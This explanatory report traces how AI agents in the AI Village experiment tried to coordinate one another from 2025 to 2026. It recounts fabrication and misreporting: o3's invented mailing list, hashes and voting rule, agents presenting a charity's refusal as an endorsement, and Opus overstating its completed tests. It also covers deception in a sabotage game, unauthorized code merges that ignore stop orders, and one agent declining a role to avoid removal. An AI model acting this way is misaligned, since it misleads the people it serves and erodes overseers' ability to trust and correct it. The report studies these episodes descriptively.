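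Tekofsky attributes the spread of the belief to "sycophantic agreement", meaning that the agents accepted each other's claims too readily. The staff's accounts and the design of the Village suggest that the shared chat and the private memory files helped that agreement last so long.

1. o3 made a specific claim. A figure like 93 sounds like something that somebody has counted.
2. o3 told Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, so it made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".
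3. The empty file looked like evidence. An agent that came across it could conclude that the list had existed and that the export had failed, which was plausible in a group that lost access to its documents all the time.
4. The other agents took the claim at face value and repeated it in the chat, so each agent could see several colleagues referring to the list. These colleagues looked like independent witnesses, but all of them were relying on o3.
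5. The agents wrote the list into their memory files as a fact, and repeated summarizing tends to preserve such conclusions, as Kozobarich observed. From then on an agent did not need to trust o3, because it found the list in its own notes.
6. When a search failed, the agents looked somewhere else. o3 even reported SHA-256 hashes (codes computed from a file's contents) for files that were not there.
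7. The agents tried to rebuild the list. Opus collected the addresses in its mailbox and ended up with a list of the agents themselves and the staff's helpdesk. Sonnet did much the same and added three venue contacts, and o3 later put in some local media outlets.

Several viewers repeatedly told the agents that the list had never existed, but the agents kept searching. The false claim was already in their memory files, whereas a correction in the chat lasts only until an agent's next memory consolidation unless the agent writes it down. On 13 June, Binksmith told them that one agent had hallucinated the sign-ups, "and then you all recorded it to your memory". The agents then accepted that the list had never existed.

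Each agent lost at least eight hours to the search, equal to four full days of the Village's running time and about a sixth of the 48 hours that AI Digest counts for the whole goal. On 16 June, two days before the event, Opus opened the actual sign-up form and found that eight people had signed up without the agents knowing.

Only the second step involved an order that another agent followed. The rest of the search came from a shared false belief, so the episode is weak evidence that the others obeyed o3. Its role as organizer may still have helped spread that belief, because a claim about the guest list is easier to accept from the agent that handles logistics. o3's claim to be the team's caller had much less effect, perhaps because every agent could tell from its own tools that it had no phone, whereas none could rule out that a list was in someone else's Google Drive.

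### The vote on the operations lead

o3's title did not come from the staff or from a vote. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that it named itself operations lead at some point, perhaps while the agents were discussing their roles, and was very keen to instruct the others from then on. It gradually turned the job into that of leader of the whole Village. Binksmith thinks that it was viewers who suggested an election, because o3 was giving so many orders.

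No other agent stood against o3, and the agents voted on whether to keep it as leader or replace it. Claude Opus 4 voted for a new leader, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet voted to keep o3. Gemini 2.5 Pro was having technical trouble and did not answer in time, and Binksmith's impression is that o3 did not vote, which left a 1–1 tie. o3 then announced that it would stay because, under the stated rules, failing to vote in time counted as a vote to keep the current leader. According to Binksmith, nobody had stated any such rule.

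The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, says in his introduction that o3 "seemed to manipulate" the vote with a tie-breaking policy. Binksmith instead describes a rule that counted Gemini's silence as a vote for o3, which changed the count from 1–1 to 2–1.

Binksmith said the vote took place "right at the end of the event". On 19 June the agents reviewed the results of a follow-up survey on leadership, so the vote was probably on 18 June or within a day of it. AI Digest does not mention the vote in its recap of the event or in its machine summaries of that goal and the holiday that followed. The details therefore come from Binksmith's memory, in an interview that The Cognitive Revolution published on 2 July. The chat messages would show what o3 wrote and whether anyone objected.

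o3 may have invented the rule on purpose. The rule was precise and self-serving, and it appeared just when o3 needed it. o3 then did something similar with the survey, which asked people who had been at the event who should lead the Village next. It announced that it had won without looking at the responses, and Sonnet checked them and corrected it. Labenz could imagine o3 hallucinating the rule at random, but he found its failure to check the survey too suspicious to put down to a mistake.

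Binksmith suggests that o3 may also have made up the rule as one more thing that sounded businesslike. It had already invented a budget, a phone and a mailing list, all of which made its own task harder. It also made mistakes that did not benefit it. When the merchandise contest ended in July, o3 thought it had received no orders, but Binksmith credited it with eight in a closing message reproduced in AI Digest's *Holiday*. o3 often made claims about documents it had not checked, so its claim about the survey is weaker evidence of a motive than it seems.

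Neither explanation is confirmed, though o3's general unreliability makes the second somewhat more likely. Tekofsky's team later searched 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did it. Tekofsky does not say whether the vote was among them. She also notes that agents told self-serving falsehoods without any sign of intent in their reasoning, and the rule may be one of these. Whatever o3 intended, the vote did not give it a mandate, so o3 still counts as a self-appointed coordinator.

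### The rotating leadership

On 19 June, the first day of a week-long holiday, the agents went through 13 responses to the survey. Nine favored rotating leadership, and the rest went to various individual agents. The machine-generated summary for that week in AI Digest's *Holiday* calls this a clear mandate. The responses came from people outside the Village, and the agents themselves had split evenly about a day earlier.

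o3 drew up the calendar for its own replacement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would lead from 24 to 29 June, followed by Opus, Gemini and finally o3, in weekly turns. AI Digest does not mention any duties or powers that came with the position, or any way of removing a leader who did badly. It does quote a poem, apparently by o3, about passing on the role, which includes the line "Now the ribbon's handed onward, charts I forged are just their bones".

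Sonnet had two working days as leader before the goal changed. On the first, 24 June, Gemini accidentally posted its password on Twitter while asking Google for help. Opus emailed the helpdesk, and Sonnet tweeted on Gemini's behalf. On the second, each agent proposed three ideas for a small software tool, and they voted for a program that schedules meetings across time zones. A viewer pointed out that many such programs already existed, so the agents decided to ask potential users what they wanted, and Sonnet began drafting a survey. Drafting the survey may have been an act of leadership, but Sonnet had been starting new work in the same way since April. AI Digest does not describe Sonnet giving an instruction as leader, or anyone asking it for a decision.

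By then the other agents had become more willing to contradict o3. A viewer was promoting an elaborate framework for organizing the agents' work, and on 25 June o3 claimed that the team had been tracking some of the framework's measures "since March" and had become 18% faster, although the Village had only opened in April. When viewers pressed it, o3 admitted that the document existed only in its private drafts, and Opus and Sonnet said they had never seen it. Two weeks earlier the same agents had spent days looking for o3's mailing list. This time they checked its claim against their shared folder. The viewers' questions probably prompted this check, and one incident does not show that the agents had learned to be more careful.

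The staff started a new contest on 26 June, halfway through Sonnet's turn. If the agents had kept to the calendar, Opus would have taken over on about 30 June, Gemini on 7 July and o3 on 14 July, while all four were competing against each other. AI Digest's accounts of those weeks contain no sign that any of these turns took place.

### The merchandise contest, 26 June to 15 July

In the contest, each agent had to set up its own online store, and the one that made the most profit would win. This left little to coordinate, since each agent needed its own account, designs and customers, and gained nothing by giving work to a rival. According to the machine-generated summary in AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, the spirit of collaboration disappeared at once.

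The agents still helped each other with technical problems by sharing fixes. For the first week they also maintained shared folders and troubleshooting guides, until a clarification of the rules on 3 July made these seem out of place. But AI Digest does not describe any agent assigning tasks to the others or setting procedures for them. In the first days, viewers probably had more influence than any agent did. They flooded the chat with invented market news about animal merchandise, and Gemini replaced its own design with a picture of a bear.

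o3 came closest to ruling on another agent's conduct. Opus had been advertising a mysterious discount of 38.5%, so o3 went through the checkout in Opus's store and published an article explaining that there was no such discount. Opus told its customers that the article only added to the mystery. It did not withdraw the claim, and o3 had no way to make it do so. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, dates o3's investigation to 14 July. The machine summary gives day 109, which cannot be right, because the contest ended on day 105.

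Opus won with a profit of $126, ahead of Sonnet with $68, o3 with $39 and Gemini with $22. These are the staff's figures, which Binksmith took from the stores' accounts. The agents' own figures were far off. Opus thought it had many more orders than it did, and Gemini thought it had sold nothing. The machine summary repeats some of these mistakes, including the claim that Gemini never listed a product.

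Organizing resumed as soon as the contest was over. The staff had closed the chat to viewers partway through the contest to see how the agents would manage without human advice. On 16 July they declared another holiday and reopened it. A viewer suggested a tabletop role-playing game, and o3 volunteered to run it. o3 adapted an existing game into a story about AI agents breaking into a large corporation, Opus and Gemini created characters, and o3 led them through the whole heist. By the June calendar, this would have been o3's week to lead the Village, but there is no sign that any of the agents remembered.

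## Organizers after the chat was closed to the public, July 2025 to late 2026

From about July 2025 viewers could no longer post in the chat, so agents that took charge rarely got the idea from outside. OpenAI's o3 kept control of the shared files for a few more weeks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then gave the most openly commanding orders of the period and named itself team coordinator. In 2026, as more of the work moved into shared code, agents increasingly steered one another through reviews, accusations and edits.

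### Shared files in the summer of 2025

The first goal, from 18 July to 12 August, was to design a benchmark (a fixed set of tests) for open-ended work and then take the tests. According to AI Digest, the agents wrote elaborate documentation for two weeks and started testing only after someone told them to. Claude Opus 4 then claimed to have finished more than 50 tests, though Tekofsky says it had done only a fraction of them. Neither account mentions an agent setting a deadline for the writing or checking another agent's results.

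A three-day holiday followed on 13 August. According to Kozobarich, the agents planned to use a new tool for asking humans to do things in the physical world. Claude Opus 4 proposed a work of art large enough to see from a satellite, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cut this down to a scavenger hunt for humans. The agents then praised one another's suggestions and added to them. Within five minutes the plan included time capsules buried around the world, environmental sensor readings, QR codes at every site, and an event that would follow the sun through 24 time zones. They called it the Global Data Mosaic.

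o3 immediately began a flowchart of how data and images would pass from one step to the next. It also planned a dashboard, three datasets and a system of location codes. Nobody had asked it to. Tekofsky's review of 2025 has no humans in the chat in these months, and Kozobarich attributes every idea in the plan to the agents. They could all add to the plan, and none of them had the job of cutting it back.

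The others soon depended on files that only o3 could open. AI Digest reports that the agents spent two of the three days trying to share a working link to the project's Google Form, which only o3 could reach. A human eventually found the right address. Some agents then discovered that their version of Firefox would not let them type in the form.

A second file, the Environment Matrix Sheet, caused a dispute that outlasted the project. It was supposed to hold the project's data, but Tekofsky writes in *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* that the agents could not find it and asked the staff for help. The staff could not find it either and concluded that the agents had hallucinated it, while the agents concluded that the staff were gaslighting them. The file did exist, but o3 had forgotten to name it.

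Kozobarich tells what seems to be the same story with the opposite ending. In her version, the agents hallucinated a document, searched for it for a day, and took the staff's correction as gaslighting. She does not name the document, so she may mean a different incident, but the details match closely. Tekofsky's version is more likely to be right because she works on the project, published it within three weeks, and was reporting her own team's mistake. Kozobarich's broader point holds either way. The agents turned out to be right about the file, but they had no good evidence for it, since their logs were evidence only that they had searched.

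The other agents therefore trusted o3 over the staff two months after they had lost four days to its imaginary list of 93 guests. The story also reached agents that had not been there. The second copy of Claude Opus 4.5, which joined months later, wrote in a Village history that the agents had learned to trust "their collective experience over official pronouncements".

### Bug reports, an experiment and a playbook, September 2025

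Gemini 2.5 Pro gained its first following by explaining why things went wrong. Kozobarich and Horwitz, in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, call it a self-appointed "Bug Czar" and describe a week in which it led the other agents in documenting 26 supposed bugs. They do not date that week, but AI Digest's summaries describe two that fit. In the last week of August, when the agents could do as they liked, they spent most of their time writing up platform bugs. In the first week of September they were supposed to hold debates but dropped them to keep documenting bugs, although Binksmith kept telling them to stop. They found they could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported.

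The agents preferred a colleague's project to the goal the staff had set, which is strong uptake. It is less certain that they were following Gemini in both weeks, because AI Digest does not say who started the bug hunt. A trace of the catalog remained in late October, when agents who had to fix the sharing settings on a Google document used what they called the "Bug B-026 workaround", a number that fits a list of 26 entries.

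Tekofsky's mechanism explains why corrections did so little. If an agent has recorded 37 interface errors in its memory file, a staff message that the interface is fine adds only one line against them, and the agent reads its next failed click as error 38. Kozobarich and Horwitz add that the Claude agents, usually the steadiest in the group, came to distrust their own observations because Gemini described its bugs in such authoritative technical language. They sometimes stopped attempting tasks they could have done. Gemini had given no order, so this influence falls outside the definition of a coordinator, but it probably made the agents readier to listen when Gemini did start giving orders.

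For their next goal, from 8 to 19 September, the agents designed and ran an experiment on how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. AI Digest credits the design to the agents as a group. They needed 126 responses and collected 39, partly because CAPTCHAs and platform errors blocked their recruiting. Then they found that they had never built the experimental conditions into the study, so there was nothing to compare. The agents had divided the work, but in two weeks none of them had confirmed that the study tested what it was meant to test.

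In the week of 29 September the staff asked the agents to give each other therapy for their recurring problems. The agents wrote a Mutual-Aid Playbook, a set of rules for getting out of repetitive loops and "sunk cost traps", and reminded one another of the rules in the chat. AI Digest credits this coaching with real changes in behavior, the largest being that Gemini, which tended to fill the chat with status updates, stayed productively silent for more than 175 minutes. AI Digest does not name an author or leader in its summary. The agents wrote the rules together, and any of them could apply a rule to any other. The playbook had the same problems with duplicate folders and corrupted documents as every earlier document, but the agents could still use the rules they repeated in the chat when nobody could open the file.

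### Gemini 2.5 Pro as team coordinator, October 2025

On 20 October the staff asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could, and within hours three agents tried to organize the work. According to the machine-generated summary in AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), Gemini proposed a joint research phase, o3 opened a strategy document, and GPT-5 set up a "Poverty Action Hub" with a master spreadsheet of benefit programs in the United States, India and Brazil. The spreadsheet mattered most because the agents turned it into a web page where people could check which benefits they qualified for. o3 wrote the core of the page, Claude 3.7 Sonnet designed how it looked, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the eligibility rules for all 12 programs. AI Digest does not say that anyone assigned these parts.

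They then spent days trying to put the page online, often with several agents checking the same broken version. At the start of the second week the staff told them to divide the work, and they did so at once. o3 took the faulty Brazil document and GPT-5 took the hosting. Claude Opus 4.1 built a second benefits checker on its own, which worked and covered six countries and more than 15 programs.

Gemini took over on 28 October. The agents had prepared a Reddit campaign, with templates and a coordination spreadsheet, but Reddit blocked every attempt to post, and the staff told them there might be no human to post for them. Gemini, which was locked out of its own email all day, declared that the "Sunk Cost Trap" principle was in effect and ordered an immediate switch to emailing charities. The Claude agents complied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to a first tier of four organizations, including GiveDirectly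 and Evidence Action, Claude 3.7 Sonnet prepared templates for a second tier, and Opus 4.1 looked for further targets. By the end of the day they had contacted more than 50 organizations.

Here an agent with no title from the staff or a vote gave an order, and several others changed what they were doing to carry it out. The order was easy to follow because nobody had to give up a working plan. Gemini also justified it with a rule that the agents had probably worked out together in the therapy week.

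The campaign failed. The only charity to send a substantive reply was Heifer International, which politely declined. The Claude agents then presented its refusal as an endorsement. Kozobarich quotes a later email claiming that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* counts seven outreach emails by Gemini, all of them truthful, seven by GPT-5 with invented endorsements, and none by o3. The agent that ordered the campaign was more honest than those that carried it out. Its order specified whom to write to, but nothing in AI Digest's account suggests that anyone set rules for what the emails could claim.

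Gemini sent its best-known messages while working on the same goal. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that it appointed itself team coordinator and told a colleague "Your goal is countermanded". In another message, it told the recipient that they owned a document and that it would wait "until you take responsibility and fix it". *Bot on earth?*, a 2026 press feature that circulates as a repost, adds that Gemini ordered Opus 4.1 to stop working on a document "to break the cycle of failure". The feature shares two quotations with the guest post and may have drawn on it, but it is the only account that names Opus 4.1 as the recipient of that order.

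Neither account gives the reply, but the chat log would show what Opus 4.1 did next. Opus 4.1 finished its own benefits checker and kept working until the goal ended, so Gemini did not stop it altogether. Gemini's orders were also inconsistent, since one was to leave a document alone and another was to repair one. Gemini therefore counts as a self-appointed coordinator for the email campaign, where others acted on its directions, but only as a possible one for the harsher messages.

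Gemini's memory file may have encouraged it to take the role, since an agent that reads every morning that it alone understands why the platform fails has a reason to overrule its colleagues. Neither account quotes the file from that month. In early September, after the staff had persuaded Gemini that most of its bugs were misclicks, Tekofsky described the file as containing reminders not to get discouraged and not to blame its tools. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe a later version full of named disasters such as the "Paperclip-Labyrinth". On 9 December, after Binksmith had explained once more that the problems were mainly user error, Gemini recorded the correction as "The Great Misinterpretation" and declared its whole framework invalid.

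*AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* refers to a deeper analysis that concluded Gemini 2.5 Pro's despair over its tasks had pushed it into misaligned behavior. That could explain the tone of its October orders, but it explains less well why the other agents followed one of them. Coordinating was also a brief exception for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which over its whole stay received almost three times as many requests as it made.

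### GPT-5's planning documents

GPT-5 began trying to organize through documents on its first day, 18 August, when it made a spreadsheet. The agents were then competing to finish as many online games as they could in a week. According to *Bot on earth?*, GPT-5 and o3 made spreadsheets to track which agents were winning, but formatted the header rows and added no useful data. No account mentions any other agent using the sheets.

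GPT-5's documents had more influence during the poverty goal, because other agents built on them. When Claude Haiku 4.5 joined on the third day, it found that the address everyone had been using for the master spreadsheet did not work. The agents also learned that day that they could not see files on each other's computers, so they began pasting everything into the chat. After Google later stopped serving their published documents, they adopted GPT-5's fallback plan of putting plain text files directly on the web host.

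Other agents also waited for documents that GPT-5 never delivered. In a forecasting project, DeepSeek-V3.2, which had only a command line, wrote programs that would start when GPT-5 posted the address of a shared tracker. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* reports that the address never came and quotes DeepSeek's complaint that its pipeline "never received the target coordinates". In January 2026, when the agents had to elect a leader, GPT-5 prepared a timetable and an online ballot, but nobody published the ballot, according to AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!*

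In these two cases the other agents accepted GPT-5's plan and lost time waiting as a result. When a plan has a deadline and an owner, other agents have a reason not to do the job themselves. Documents that nobody is waiting for can instead go unused. Kozobarich writes that the agents produce onboarding guides without pointing new agents to them, and lists of lessons that they later learn again.

### The sabotage game, March 2026

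In the winter, some agents organized by repairing other agents' work. During a competition called Challenge Week, Gemini 3 Pro rewrote Gemini 2.5 Pro's entry so that it met the rules and could be graded, according to AI Digest's summary *Gemini 3 Pro*. It also recovered a submission by Haiku 4.5 that had disappeared on GitHub, and when the agents' museum project leaked IP addresses, it did the security audit for the agent responsible. It gave no orders, but it did decide what counted as a compliant entry. The summary mentions no objections.

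In March 2026 the staff asked the agents to build a role-playing game together and check one another's work for sabotage. Each day every agent secretly rolled a virtual die, and any agent that rolled a one became a saboteur, who had to slip a reference to an egg into the code without being noticed. Every agent could vote to remove a suspect, but none had the role of judge, so whoever made an accusation decided what the group argued about.

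DeepSeek-V3.2 made the most successful false accusation in Kozobarich's account. GPT-5 had submitted badly indented code. DeepSeek assigned the letters E and G to the irregular spaces and read the resulting string as a hidden signature for "egg". The file contained no egg, and the spacing followed no pattern. The agents voted GPT-5 out.

A true accusation failed in the same game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in a routine progress update that it had rolled a one, and Claude Opus 4.5 immediately pointed this out. Sonnet 4.5 denied having written the message, and kept denying it after Opus 4.6 had produced it with its timestamp. Sonnet 4.5 argued that the others had confused its private memory with the public chat. Some agents could not find the message and began to doubt it existed, and Opus 4.5 eventually apologized for "amplifying unverified information".

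Two other accusations proved wrong, and the accusers responded differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had just joined, announced "CONFIRMED SABOTAGE" in a proposed code change and closed it. The next morning it found that it had misread the comparison between the two versions, took the blame and said it would restore the change. In the other case, the agents voted out the second copy of Opus 4.5 after a technical failure. When the staff confirmed that the failure was real, the agents acknowledged this but kept the vote. One of them wrote in its memory that the copy had falsely claimed to have platform issues.

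DeepSeek won with an invented pattern, and Opus 4.5 lost even though a timestamped message supported it. Kozobarich attributes this to the agents treating agreement as evidence, so that an early confident statement or a confident denial sways the group more than a log does. A weak defense by GPT-5 might also explain part of the difference, but Kozobarich does not report how it defended itself.

The accusers coordinated in a narrow sense, since they proposed rulings and the group enforced them. But the staff's rules invited everyone to do this, so the game is weak evidence about which agents seek authority unprompted. The game may still have affected DeepSeek, which began to stand out for directing others only after February.

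The players varied widely in how far they accepted the roles the die gave them. Tekofsky reports in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* that only Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 deceived the group, both on their second try. GPT-5.1 forgot to sabotage anything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the role because, according to *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, it did not want to risk a vote that would stop it from working on the game.

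### The charity goal, repeated in 2026

In spring 2026, the staff gave the newest models the same task that had opened the Village a year earlier, raising money for charity, and a similar number of hours to do it. This time the agents raised funds for Doctors Without Borders. Repeating the task comes close to testing whether stronger models divide the same work differently. The 2026 column of the table draws mostly on Tekofsky's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026), and the entry on shared documents in 2025 comes from AI Digest.

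| Job | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Donation page | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A Claude Opus model |
| Twitter | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hundreds of followers | GPT-5.4, barely ten followers |
| Watching what the others did | GPT-4.1, with incorrect reports | GPT-5.4, through repeated searches of the Village's history |
| Shared procedure | Documents and trackers that colleagues could not open | Rules for proving to donors that the campaign was genuine |
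| Humans in the chat | Yes | No |
| Money raised | $1,984 | $510 |

Each job usually went to a model from the same developer in both years. A Claude model set up the donation page, and an OpenAI model monitored the other agents without helping much. Tekofsky compares GPT-5.4's searches to refreshing a mailbox to avoid being assigned new work, which is nearly the opposite of managing. The clearest change was on Twitter, where an OpenAI model took over the account and did far worse than Sonnet had.

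No account of the 2026 campaign names a leader. *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders*, a post by gemini-3-1-pro on the developer site Dev.to, describes agents that work independently and coordinate in real time through the chat. The post was an appeal for donations and presents the team at its best, but Tekofsky's account is consistent with it. Sonnet 4.6 wrote strange marketing copy on a message board for agents. A Claude Opus model posted 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on the small blogging platform ClawPrint. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, arrived in the last days and copied the others' habit of posting to agents and then waiting.

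The agents did share a procedure. Kozobarich writes that they worried humans would not trust an AI-run appeal, so they relied on official donation links and public receipts, under the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians". They then put more effort into building and advertising these checks than into reaching donors. The staff's rules against contacting strangers made outreach harder, but she thinks the agents also misjudged what was holding donations back. They had similarly lost time to coordination documents in 2025, but unlike those, the 2026 documents worked.

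The totals are weak evidence of how valuable either arrangement was. Tekofsky attributes the drop from about $2,000 to $510 mainly to the audience, because viewers who could talk to the agents had been the main donors in 2025 and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The agents had also just spent a week talking to agents outside the Village, and they kept promoting the fundraiser mostly to other AIs.

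### Two rooms, and one afternoon in a shared one

The division of the chat into #best and #rest changed what some agents did for others. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked in both rooms. In #best, the room for the charity campaign, it wrote posts, ran scripts and fixed bugs. It also did research, which GPT-5.5 checked. In a message quoted by AI Digest that opens "Ah, GPT-5.5, you caught me!", Gemini admitted that it had scored 160 items with a script based on its own assumptions because it had no access to a model that could evaluate them.

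In #rest the same agent called itself the "Cartographer" and the "Meerkat Sentinel" and kept a register of other agents' milestones. For days it certified the number of text fragments that Claude Opus 4.5 had produced, which had passed 845,000. Opus 4.5 has the second-highest balance of requests in that room, so Gemini may have been helping with its project, though AI Digest does not say whether Opus 4.5 asked for the certifications.

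On 22 June 2026 the staff brought the agents together in one room to help Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had become convinced that an adversary was sabotaging its computer. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that fifteen agents turned up and had no appointed leader. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 pushed for running basic network tests before touching any firewall. Gemini ran the tests, found that the network worked, and withdrew its theory.

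The agents could also control Gemini's computer remotely, and when several typed at once, they garbled one another's commands. Claude Opus 4.7 told everyone except one designated driver to stop typing. Soon afterwards Gemini's installation was running cleanly, and fifteen minutes later the program was working. The summary does not record who the driver was or who stopped because of the message, but the timing suggests that the others complied. An order suited the situation because every agent could see the damage and only one could usefully type.

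That afternoon, DeepSeek-V3.2 offered five educational games it had prepared about censorship-resistant technology. It offered them about forty times, even after several agents had asked it to stop. When it also offered to write Gemini a manifesto, Claude Sonnet 4.6 objected openly. DeepSeek had no authority, but its persistence got two of the games onto Gemini's new site by the end of the day.

*AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* describes the same habit more generally, saying that DeepSeek-V3.2 tries to win agents over to its own schemes when it should be working on its goal. It also ranks DeepSeek as the agent that dupes others most often, as far as the staff can detect. A post on persuasion by DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Pro, listed in AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers*, has the subtitle "Numbermaxxing, patternmaxxing and evangelizing". The subtitle fits the invented egg signature,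 the forty offers and Gemini's numbered bugs.

### Separate goals and a census, July to November 2026

From 6 July until early November, each agent had its own goal, such as maximizing its followers on a social network or the length of a web serial. Agents still became involved in one another's work, although separate goals should have left little to organize. The longest partnership was between Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had to write fiction, and Claude Opus 4.8, which became its publisher. AI Digest reports that Gemini pasted its chapters into the chat because its tools were broken. Opus 4.8 typeset them, corrected continuity errors, and sometimes read the text off Gemini's screen by remote access.

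Opus 4.8 gradually took over the decisions as well. It renamed chapters whose titles Gemini had already used, and gently declared one novel, *The Silent City*, complete after about 377 chapters. Gemini followed this with a book of more than 4,400 poems. It still wrote as if it were giving permission, telling Opus 4.8 to "please proceed with publishing" under a title that Opus 4.8's correction had prompted. Gemini could publish nothing without Opus 4.8, which also decided what each piece was called, though Gemini might look like the one in charge because it made the requests.

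Gemini 3.1 Pro was supposed to gain followers on Twitter, but its progress suffered because it kept posting to GitHub for other agents until the staff told it to stop. The other agents may have needed this help because some agents' GitHub accounts were banned, as the staff had acknowledged in June. Gemini reached about 145 followers before Twitter suspended its account.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less willing to accept a rule from a colleague. When GPT-5.1 corrected it for replying to humans, it answered that its own prompt allowed this. Agents with separate goals can no longer assume that their colleagues have the same instructions. This makes it harder for any agent to enforce the staff's rules, because another agent can always cite a prompt that its colleagues cannot see.

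Some of the joint work had no obvious organizer. Three agents with different goals drafted a post together, partly in response to Claude Opus 4.6's refusal to repay a loan on a prediction market. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by the outside observer floomf2653, treats the draft as an example of agents reinforcing one another's mistakes.

On 11 November the agents returned to a common task, a live map of the world's AI agents. The project came closer to having a chain of command than any earlier one. As "deployment writer", Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposed to merge a change to the shared code only with explicit authorization for that exact version. According to the machine summary on its profile, it reviewed changes that nobody had assigned to it, merged some of them, and approved one after checking three of its twelve items. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, ordered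 it to stop several times. Gemini promised "disciplined, silent inaction" each time, but later acted on a command to publish meant for someone else.

According to a section headed "Command Structure" in Gemini's memory file from that month, the "project leadership" made Gemini work in a pair with Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, because four of its code changes in a row had failed. The file's opening pages do not specify whether that leadership consisted of agents or staff, and AI Digest does not explain how GPT-6 Astra came to give orders. Astra was doing an assigned job if the agents or the staff had put it in charge of releases, but if it stepped in because Gemini kept breaking the build, it was a self-appointed coordinator whose orders were poorly followed. Gemini's five most recent computer sessions, from 21 November, were all titled "Proactive MR review", meaning that it was reviewing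 proposed code changes on its own initiative, which suggests that the orders had not settled the matter.

### Developers and generations

Tekofsky's September 2025 sketch of the first eleven models described OpenAI's as confused spreadsheet enthusiasts, Anthropic's as earnest workhorses, and Gemini as the Village's diagnostician. This fits how the 2025 models tried to organize one another. o3 and GPT-5 used documents, Gemini used theories of what was broken, and the Claude agents mostly did what the plan required. When Tekofsky writes in her review of the year that Claude agents led on nearly every goal, she means that they got the best results.

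OpenAI's later models do not fit that description. GPT-5.2 argued for running tests, GPT-5.5 audited a colleague's data, and GPT-5.4 mostly watched. OpenAI then produced both Sol, which AI Village called the least bossy model in August 2026, and Astra, which was giving repeated orders in November. Different assigned roles could explain much of that contrast, but the contrast still makes a common OpenAI style unlikely.

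Google's models behaved more alike. Gemini 2.5 Pro styled itself coordinator and historian, and Gemini 3.1 Pro called itself Cartographer and Sentinel. Kozobarich and Horwitz saw a similar use of names and titles in Gemini 3 Pro, which called its tasks operations and recorded a polite request from the staff as an "ADMINISTRATIVE ALERT". These titles seldom gave the models authority, and the October email campaign is the only well-documented case of a Gemini model's order changing what several agents were doing.

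The Claude models changed most from one generation to the next. In 2025 they adopted Gemini's beliefs about bugs and carried out its email campaign. In 2026 Opus 4.7 told a whole room to stop typing, Opus 4.8 decided when another agent's novel was finished, and Sonnet 4.6 publicly rebuked DeepSeek. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* reports a similar change across the Village, from agents that worked together by default to agents whose responses vary. The high agreement rates of the 2026 agents are evidence against a general change, so the new refusals may be limited to a few insistent colleagues, especially DeepSeek.

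The tools changed as well as the models. In 2025 the agents shared Google documents that often would not open, so whoever could open a file had power over the others. By 2026 much of their shared work was code on GitHub and then GitLab, where a change takes effect only when some agent merges it, and reviewing became a way to control others. A newer model placed in the 2025 setting might well have hoarded spreadsheets too.

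Gemini 2.5 Pro was present in both periods with the same weights, but it went from giving orders in October 2025 to promising to obey them thirteen months later. By then it was working among much stronger models and had a memory file that described its public failures.

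## Leaders chosen by vote and by fine-tuning in 2026

Three times between January and July 2026, the staff formally put an agent in charge of others. In January they told the agents to elect a leader, in late May they asked some of the strongest agents to train a leader, and at the end of June they had a different agent play a demanding client each day. Earlier attempts at formal leadership had come from the agents and viewers. Neither o3's disputed vote nor the rotation calendar of June 2025 gave any agent a working mandate.

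The elected leader chose the projects, while other agents settled procedural questions and ran the repairs. The fine-tuned leader directed nearly everything in its room, and its followers carried out almost every task it gave them. But the staff had told those followers to obey, so their obedience is weak evidence about the leader.

### The election of January 2026

On Monday 5 January, Binksmith asked the agents to elect a leader, who would then choose the week's goal. Several Claude and Gemini agents proposed voting rules and platforms, according to a machine-generated summary that AI Digest posted while the goal was still running. GPT-5's online ballot never appeared. The agents waited for it past the 10:35 deadline until 11:25, then gave up and voted in the chat. By then they had used almost an hour and a half of a four-hour day.

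The agents used approval voting, in which each voter may back any number of candidates. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received nine approvals. The Village had only about ten agents, so many of them must have approved all three, which fits their habit of agreeing to whatever a colleague suggests. DeepSeek then won a quick runoff with seven votes, while one rival received one vote and the other none.

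AI Digest does not report why the agents preferred DeepSeek. If they also held the runoff in the chat, later voters could see earlier votes, and a lopsided result may reflect the first few votes as much as a shared opinion. The Village ran this election once, whereas researchers who simulate elections among agents can repeat them to check for this effect.

As leader, DeepSeek mostly picked projects and announced that they were finished. It chose an interactive fiction game first and, on Friday, a knowledge base about the Village. Other agents made many of the decisions in between.

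On Tuesday the banner in the agents' prompts still had the instruction to elect a leader, which caused some confusion about whether they had to vote again. GPT-5.1 ruled that DeepSeek's term lasted a week, and the others accepted this and went back to work. Nobody had asked GPT-5.1 to interpret the rules, so on this point it acted as a self-appointed coordinator. It had a good argument, since the goal referred to "this week's goal". The ruling lasted only until Friday, when the agents held another election after finishing the game. DeepSeek won 9–0, with its opponent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also voting for it.

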